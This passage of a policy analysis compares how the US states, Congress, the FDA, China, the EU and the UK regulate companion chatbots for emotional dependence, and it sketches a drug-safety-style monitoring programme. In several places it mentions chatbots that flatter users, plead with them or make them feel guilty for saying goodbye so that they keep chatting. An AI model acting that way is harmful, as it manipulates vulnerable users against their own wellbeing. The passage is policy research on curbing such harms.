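Enforcement may be weak. JCOTS points out that these states have no technical agency to define vague terms such as "reasonable efforts", and that attorneys general have few staff to handle many kinds of consumer problems. Companies might also argue that a chatbot's replies are protected speech. A rule against chatbots saying "I love you" to a child seems more open to that challenge than a requirement to report figures, but it is too early to know how courts will treat either.

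### Congress and the White House

Congress had not passed any chatbot law by August 2026. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would ban minors from using AI companions and require companies to verify the age of everyone with a companion account. JCOTS listed it as introduced but not passed. The House had passed the broader KIDS Act, which would require break reminders for minors after three hours.

The SAFE BOTs Act, another House bill, contains the most useful research provision. It would direct the health secretary to run a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. Four years is long enough to detect dependence that develops slowly, although the chatbots would change many times during the study. The bill would also stop states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers. If it passed, Washington and California could lose some of their stricter rules years before the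 study's results were available.

President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws, through a December 2025 executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome ones. The Commerce Secretary had until 11 March to publish a list of burdensome laws, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and this one exempted child-safety protections. JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors because of that exemption. This helps explain why adults have so few protections, even though nearly all the experimental evidence is about adults.

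### Why the FDA does not regulate most companions

The FDA regulates software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. This covers a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression but generally not one sold as a friend, even if a depressed user talks to both in the same way. A company can therefore stay outside the FDA's authority largely by avoiding medical claims.

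In November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed chatbots that provide talk therapy. *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026), an article in Public Citizen's newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, reports that Public Citizen urged the agency to require at least two randomised trials before approving one. Such trials would be a good test of whether the therapy works. But the article also notes that clinical studies of these chatbots often ignore dependence and social withdrawal, so the trials would detect these harms only if researchers looked for them and ran the trials for long enough.

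The FDA had not approved any AI psychotherapy chatbot by early February 2026. Even a strict approval process would not cover ordinary companion chatbots, and it might encourage makers of therapy apps to relabel their products as wellness apps.

States have partly filled this gap with rules about who may practise medicine. Illinois banned the use of AI for independent therapeutic decisions in August 2025. In May 2026, according to JCOTS, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI over a chatbot named Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. Such laws can stop a chatbot from claiming to be a therapist, but they don't prohibit it from claiming to be a girlfriend.

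### China's duty to detect dependence

Of the countries discussed here, only China explicitly requires companies to respond to dependence in adults as well as children. Its rules took effect on 15 July 2026. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026), a state media article, reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, wrote them with four other government bodies. The rules cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research.

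Companies must detect emotional distress, step in during a crisis and limit excessive use. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the company must display a noticeable alert that the content comes from AI. After two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user how long they have been chatting. When a user asks to stop, the company must end the conversation immediately and may not try to keep them talking.

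Yang gives no threshold for excessive dependence, such as a score or a pattern of failed attempts to quit. If companies can choose their own threshold, the company with the least sensitive detector will have to send the fewest alerts. The alert is mild enough that false alarms do little harm, but users already know most of what it says.

The indirect effects were much stronger. Three large platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, suspended their customisable characters, including virtual romantic partners and recreations of dead people. The rules as Yang describes them did not explicitly require this. The companies may have decided that checking every character would cost more than the feature was worth. Yang mentions no independent audits or published figures on dependence, so outsiders may never learn whether users were better off.

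### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act has no special rules for companion chatbots. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits vulnerabilities such as a person's age or disability, to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that pressured lonely users to stay might break this rule, but a regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the likely harm. Since August 2026, companies have also had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI.

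The EU AI Act's system for monitoring products after release covers only "high-risk" uses, which probably exclude most companion chatbots. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. A suicide linked to ChatGPT could qualify, but the case of a user who gradually stopped seeing friends probably would not. Data-protection law also applies, and Italy used it against Replika in 2023.

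The United Kingdom relies mainly on the Online Safety Act, which covers services where users share content with each other, search engines, and pornography sites. An app on which people publish their own chatbot characters may be covered, but a private companion chatbot with no sharing or search features may not be. In early 2026 the government announced plans to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This extension would do little about dependence, because users can become dependent on a chatbot that produces nothing illegal.

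The Act is more relevant to services within its scope that children are likely to use. These services must assess how features that increase children's use affect the risk of harm. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information, impose fines and ask a court to restrict a service.

### The regimes compared

| Law | Stated goal | Data reported | Outcome measured | Independent check | Power to force a change |
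|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Crisis referral and disclosure | None | None | None | Attorney general can sue |
| California, SB 243 | Safer companions | Crisis referrals and procedures, from July 2027 | None | None | Injured users can seek a court order |
| California, Adam's Law | Child safety | Audit summaries | None required | Audits by 2029; smaller companies exempt until 2032 | Court orders and fines per child |
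| Washington | Disclosure, crisis support and protection of minors | Crisis referrals and procedures | None | None | Consumer-protection lawsuits |
| Oregon | Disclosure and crisis referral | Crisis referrals and procedures | None | None | Lawsuits by users |
| China | Less emotional dependence | None described by Yang | None described by Yang | None described by Yang | Government regulators |
| European Union | No harmful manipulation; disclosure | Serious incidents, for the most capable models | Serious harm, but not dependence as such | Public authorities | Fines and orders to withdraw a product |
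| United Kingdom | Protection from illegal content and content harmful to children | Risk assessments, for services in scope | None for dependence | Ofcom | Fines and court orders |

Four of the eight regimes (California's two, Washington's and Oregon's) require companion chatbot companies to provide regular figures or reports, but a company can satisfy all four by reporting only process measures. New York requires no reports. The EU's incident reports cover harm, but only when it is severe and someone has linked it to one of the largest models.

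None of the American laws has an equivalent of the REMS assessment, and the states lack the FDA's power to add conditions to a product already on sale when new evidence of harm appears. Their attorneys general usually have to go to court and show that a company broke an existing rule. If a new model made twice as many adults dependent as its predecessor without using a banned technique, the attorneys general might have no violation to prosecute.

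## Would a REMS-style programme suit companion chatbots?

Roughly half of a REMS-style programme would suit companion chatbots. A REMS requires a company to measure a harm and correct its product. Those duties could work better for chatbots than they did for opioids, because a chatbot's maker can see how people use it and change it quickly. A REMS also controls who gets the product, which mostly wouldn't work for chatbots because nobody prescribes them and no test shows who can use one safely.

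### The comparison, part by part

| Part of a REMS | For a companion chatbot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regular assessments against a goal | Carries over | The maker already holds usage data, but 18 months is too long to wait |
| Power to require changes | Carries over | A software update reaches every user |
| Shared programme for similar products | Carries over | Several apps may run on the same model |
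| Leaflets and warnings | Carries over, with little benefit | Users already know most of what a warning would tell them |
| Registry and monitoring of each patient | Needs a substitute | Following a random sample of consenting users is less intrusive |
| Certified pharmacies | Needs a substitute | App stores can remove a product but can't assess a customer |
| Certified prescribers | Fails | There is no prescriber |
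| Proof of safe conditions | Fails, except for age | No test for dependence is accurate enough to decide who gets access |
| Use only in certain settings | Fails | People use companions in private, on their own phones |

The biggest difference between companion chatbots and drugs under a REMS is that nobody prescribes the chatbots. The FDA could restrict a prescription chatbot much as it restricts thalidomide, and its advisers considered such a product in November 2025, according to Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). But a patient whose doctor refused to prescribe it could still use a free companion app.

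Companionship has no clear dose. It could be measured in minutes, messages or warmth, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth. A one-hour daily limit would annoy many contented users and do nothing for dependent users whose chats are short.

Companion chatbots also keep changing after release. Researchers can combine several years of data on morphine because morphine made in 2016 works like morphine made in 2012, but they can't safely combine data across versions of a chatbot. A programme therefore needs a rule for when an update counts as a new product. It could run the same simulated conversations before and after every update, and treat the updated chatbot as a new product if flattery or pleading rises by more than a set amount. This would be a better guide than the number of changed lines of code, since one new instruction can make a chatbot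 much more affectionate.

The last difficulty is that a REMS is meant to keep a drug's benefits above its risks, and a companion chatbot has no approved use whose benefits can be weighed against dependence. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that everyday chatbot use complicates the ideas of "intended use", "benefit-risk" and "postmarket performance", and a REMS depends on all three.

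### Bernstein's plan: approval, reporting and recall

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a brief for the Brookings Institution, the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026) makes the fullest proposal to regulate companion chatbots like drugs. Bernstein describes them as a public health problem with three layers of harm: missing guardrails, addictive design, and damage to social skills, especially children's. Bernstein proposes that regulators judge software by its effect on health, regardless of the use its maker intends.

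Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot stays within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. After launch, it would have to report harms and changes in use, such as users spending more time on the chatbot, for as long as the product was available. Schools and others that provide chatbots might have to report too. The FDA, the FTC or a new agency could order a recall. The company could then disable only the harmful feature through a remote update, as car makers already do to fix some defects.

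Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, and Bernstein expects the threat of compulsion to be enough in most cases for companion chatbots too. It would also help companies that want to be careful, because their competitors would have to meet the same minimum standard.

Recall is the strongest part of the plan, and approval before sale is the weakest. A trial before launch would probably be too small to catch rare cases of dependence, and proving that a chatbot does not displace relationships would take even longer. Releasing each version to a random share of users first would produce better evidence, though some of those users would bear the risk of becoming dependent.

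Bernstein also argues that bills to ban companions for minors, such as the GUARD Act, are really recalls, because a company could bring its product back once it was safe. The comparison is strained because a recalled car is still a car after its airbag is fixed. By Bernstein's own account, the GUARD Act covers chatbots that simulate companionship, so a company could return to the children's market only with something other than a companion. That makes the bill a ban, which may be the right policy for children.

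### Duties, ratings and lawsuits

The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) lists the ways the law could classify companions, as consumer products, platforms, medical tools, something like relationships, or agents acting for their users. Most of the rival proposals start from one of the non-medical categories.

A duty of loyalty treats the company as someone the user has to trust, and would forbid it from putting engagement ahead of the user's wellbeing. A North Carolina bill that Bernstein cites goes further and would prohibit fostering emotional dependence, but doesn't list the features that foster it. At Brookings' panel on the brief, *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), the health-law scholar Sara Gerke compared a duty of loyalty to a doctor's duty to a patient, since the company knows much more than a vulnerable user. Bernstein replied that such a duty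 leaves the product on the market. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, by contrast, warns that companies unsure what loyalty requires may restrict all users as a precaution.

Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, prefer an open-ended duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They want the duty to go beyond a checklist, because a company can meet every item on one and still exploit its users. They cite the UK, where a planned general duty for online platforms became a set of fairly specific rules under pressure from companies that wanted certainty. They think Australia's regime is the best model of the existing ones they studied. Industry drafts the code there, and a regulator approves and enforces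 it, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. The paper discloses that one of the three has an honorary advisory role with that regulator.

A broad duty would let regulators act against a harmful model that breaks no specific rule, but they would still need evidence of the harm.

In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Goutbeek (2026) proposes an independent ratings body that would produce some of that evidence, modelled on the European programme that crash-tests new cars. That programme cannot ban a car, but when the Rover 100 got one star in 1997, demand collapsed and the maker stopped producing it. Goutbeek also wants a law against obstructing outside testers, and limits on advertising in products that people use for emotional support. Advertising, unlike a flat subscription, rewards a company for longer conversations.

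Crash ratings are useful because they track real injuries. In a study that Goutbeek cites, five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars. Researchers have not yet shown a similar link between a chatbot's test score and dependence among its users. Demand may also differ. Few people want a car that protects them poorly in a crash, but when Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three chatbots, most preferred the flattering one.

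Fathom's *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots* proposes that licensed private bodies test products against outcomes set by the state, such as no "measurable increases in user emotional dependency over time". Fathom accepts that there is no agreed way to measure this, but argues that setting the outcome first would create pressure to develop one. The opioid record suggests otherwise, since the FDA dropped its goal without finding a way to measure the training programme's effect. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* would require published audits of whether heavy emotional use goes with rising loneliness, but such a correlation would not show that chatbots caused the loneliness.

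Lawsuits do not require a new agency. In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Gordon-Tapiero argues that courts could treat a design that encourages dependence as a product defect, and punish companies for failing to warn vulnerable users. Plaintiffs already combine these claims with negligence claims, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026) would write the product liability approach into law for all chatbots and users of all ages. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but mainly about deaths and other serious injuries, which are easier to prove than a gradual loss of friends.

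### Objections and replies

Adults are entitled to attachments that other people think unwise. Someone who happily spends every evening with a chatbot has harmed nobody. Public support for restrictions doesn't settle whether they are justified. In a Fathom poll, 59% of Americans still backed restrictions on companions when told that lonely people might lose access, but most of those supporters would not be the ones losing it. The best argument for intervening is that dependent users find it hard to cut back. If the chatbot stops making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, they can leave more easily, and a contented user can still chat all evening. For adults, a programme should therefore change how the chatbot behaves without limiting how long they use it. *AI Companions and Family Law* notes that people accept rules for minors more readily than rules for adults, so stricter limits for children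 would be easier to pass.

In the United States, companies would argue that restrictions on chatbots violate free speech, and similar arguments have succeeded against social media laws. A federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against features that platforms know can harm users (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025), and another judge blocked Virginia's daily time limits for minors (DLA Piper, *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked*, 2026). Both rulings are preliminary, and an appeals court partly lifted a block on California's child-safety law in March (Bloomberg Government, *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed*, 2026).

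Bernstein replies that the targets are functional design features, and that the court in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to treat chatbot output as protected speech. A jury has also found Meta and YouTube liable for defective design that addicted a minor. The design argument is stronger for push notifications than for flattery, which is entirely words. Compulsory public warnings may be vulnerable too, since the trade group NetChoice has sued over Minnesota's mental-health labels (Grande, 2026, *Tech Group Aims To Halt Minn. Social Media Warning Mandate*).

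A recall could take support away from people who have little else. An emergency doctor quoted in Futurism's *Intimacy Economy* pointed out that if a bus hits a therapist, 30 people lose their therapist. An update to a popular companion can affect hundreds of thousands of people on the same day. It also leaves them no time to adjust, whereas patients may still have pills in the cupboard after a drug recall. Bernstein replies that recalls are temporary and that delay lets more people become attached. That supports acting early, but it doesn't help people already attached. Unless the danger is immediate, a regulator should phase in the change for them.

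Monitoring also means examining intimate conversations. On the Brookings panel, Darrell West noted that US medical privacy law protects what someone tells a therapist but not what they tell a companion chatbot. Bernstein points out that companies already collect this information for advertising and training, which answers the complaint that reporting is too burdensome. Privacy is still a concern, because every further organisation with a copy could leak it. A programme can reduce this risk by following only a sample of consenting users and leaving transcripts on the company's servers.

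Fraser and colleagues warn against medicalising users' distress, and note that psychologists do not usually describe comparable bonds between people as dependency. Bernstein's brief is open to this criticism because it compares a lack of social connection to smoking 15 cigarettes a day, although the trials have not shown that chatbots cause isolation on a similar scale. A programme can avoid the problem by recording users' failed attempts to cut down and the harm their use has caused them, rather than how attached they are to the chatbot.

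The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) objects that FDA-style paperwork raises costs and makes products less accessible. Large companies could absorb these costs more easily than small competitors. If each survey answer cost $10, a study that needed 23,000 answers would cost $230,000. An app with 20,000 users could not afford that and would not have enough users to survey. Small apps could instead report serious harms, pass simulated tests and share a survey with other apps that use the same model. Duties should depend on the number of users rather than revenue, since an app with modest revenue can still harm many people.

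Strict rules may also drive users to foreign apps or to models they run on their own computers. Bernstein would require Apple and Google to remove non-compliant apps from their US stores, and suggests payment restrictions like those the US uses against online gambling. Australia's code also covers sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. Fraser and colleagues recommend this approach to other countries. It could slow the spread of a harmful model, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Bernstein told the panel that users who run into guardrails on one platform move to the next, so a programme has to find out where people go when they leave.

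### A programme for an app with a million users

This programme is for a hypothetical companion app with a million adult users a month. The numbers are illustrative, but each part of the design responds to something that went wrong with opioids.

Before anything changes, an independent body surveys a random sample of users, including some who have recently left. It asks the same two questions as the earlier randomised test, about failed attempts to cut down and harm to the rest of their lives. Suppose 10,000 people answer and 3% report both. If they are typical, the true figure is probably between 2.7% and 3.3%. The regulator then aims for 2.4% within two years, or 6,000 fewer dependent users. A measured target would address the complaint in *When Compliance Is Not Safety* that current rules put documentation ahead of demonstrable safety. The opioid makers had no baseline because they did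 not test doctors before the training. The survey would still miss people who don't recognise or admit a problem.

A fall to 2.4% would not by itself show that the company's programme worked, because the rate might have fallen anyway. Opioid prescribing, for example, was already falling when the training programme for it began. The company therefore gives each safety change to a random share of users first. By the earlier calculation, it needs about 23,000 survey answers to detect a fall of this size.

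The baseline rate also determines whether the goal can be tested. If only 0.15% of the app's users were dependent (OpenAI's figure for possible signs of attachment to ChatGPT), detecting a fall of one-fifth would take about 470,000 survey responses. If 30% of people replied, the company would have to invite 1.6 million users, more than the app has. The regulator would then need to aim for a larger reduction, such as halving the rate, or combine results from several apps.

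The independent body, perhaps a university or a public hospital, holds the survey answers, the usage logs of people in the sample, and a record of who had which version and when. Nobody could measure the effect of the opioid courses, partly because there was no list of the doctors who had been trained. The company must also hand over complaints and internal warnings about dependence within 15 days, even though dependence is a known risk, so that they don't stay in its files as Purdue's sales notes did. Companies fund the body through a levy that the regulator collects, so it does not depend on their goodwill. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* suggests adding a public register where users, relatives and clinicians can report harm. None of these measures would reveal warnings that employees deliberately left unwritten.

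Every quarter, the body publishes separate results for each version of the app and each main type of character, whereas the opioid programmes combined the results of many products. Characters with only a few thousand users would still have too few to be assessed separately. The app should also display its version number, which a doctor could include when reporting a harm. RAPS reports that the American Psychiatric Association asked the FDA to require model identifiers on labels for AI tools.

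The regulator has 45 days to respond to each report. If it misses the deadline, the independent body's proposed corrections to the methods take effect automatically. The FDA's late reviews let opioid makers repeat their mistakes. A deadline can't guarantee a good review, but it would prevent a late one from leading to another year of bad data.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. The programme therefore fixes these in advance:

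| What happens | Required response | Penalty for not responding |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier flags 10% more users on a new version than on the old one | People check a fresh sample of conversations within two weeks | $10,000 for each day of delay |
| After three months, the dependent share is 0.6 points higher on the new version | New users get the old version while the company corrects the new one | 2% of annual revenue |
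| The difference remains after the correction | Existing users return to the old version over several weeks | No new sign-ups |
| The chatbot encourages self-harm | The company disables the behaviour at once | A court order and the largest fine |

If the classifier flags 90% of dependent users and 1% of other users, a rise in dependence from 3% to 3.6% would increase the number of flags by about 15%, enough to trigger the first response. With 11,400 survey answers for each version, chance alone would produce a rise of 0.6 percentage points in fewer than one comparison in 100. The system would miss smaller increases in dependence and any harm that takes more than three months to appear.

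Under the opioid programmes, a maker could miss a goal without penalty, and the harshest sanction could have hurt patients. Under the chatbot programme, a company that misses a goal must follow a correction plan and is fined only if it doesn't. Closing sign-ups hurts the company without taking companions away from existing users. A rich company might still prefer to pay the fine rather than follow the plan.

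The programme ends after three years unless the randomised comparisons, taken together, show that it has reduced dependence and follow-up surveys show that people have not moved to something worse. Neither the company nor the regulator may replace this goal with a count of warnings shown or staff trained, a retreat similar to the one the FDA made with opioids. The three-year period pauses whenever the company withholds data, so that the company cannot end the programme by obstructing it. The duty to report serious harms continues whether or not the programme ends.

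This rule could end a programme that works. If the threat of penalties made the company more careful with every version, users in both halves of each comparison would benefit, and the measured difference between them would be close to zero. Detecting that effect would require a comparison with similar apps outside the programme, so the regulator should enrol a randomly chosen group of apps a year before the rest.
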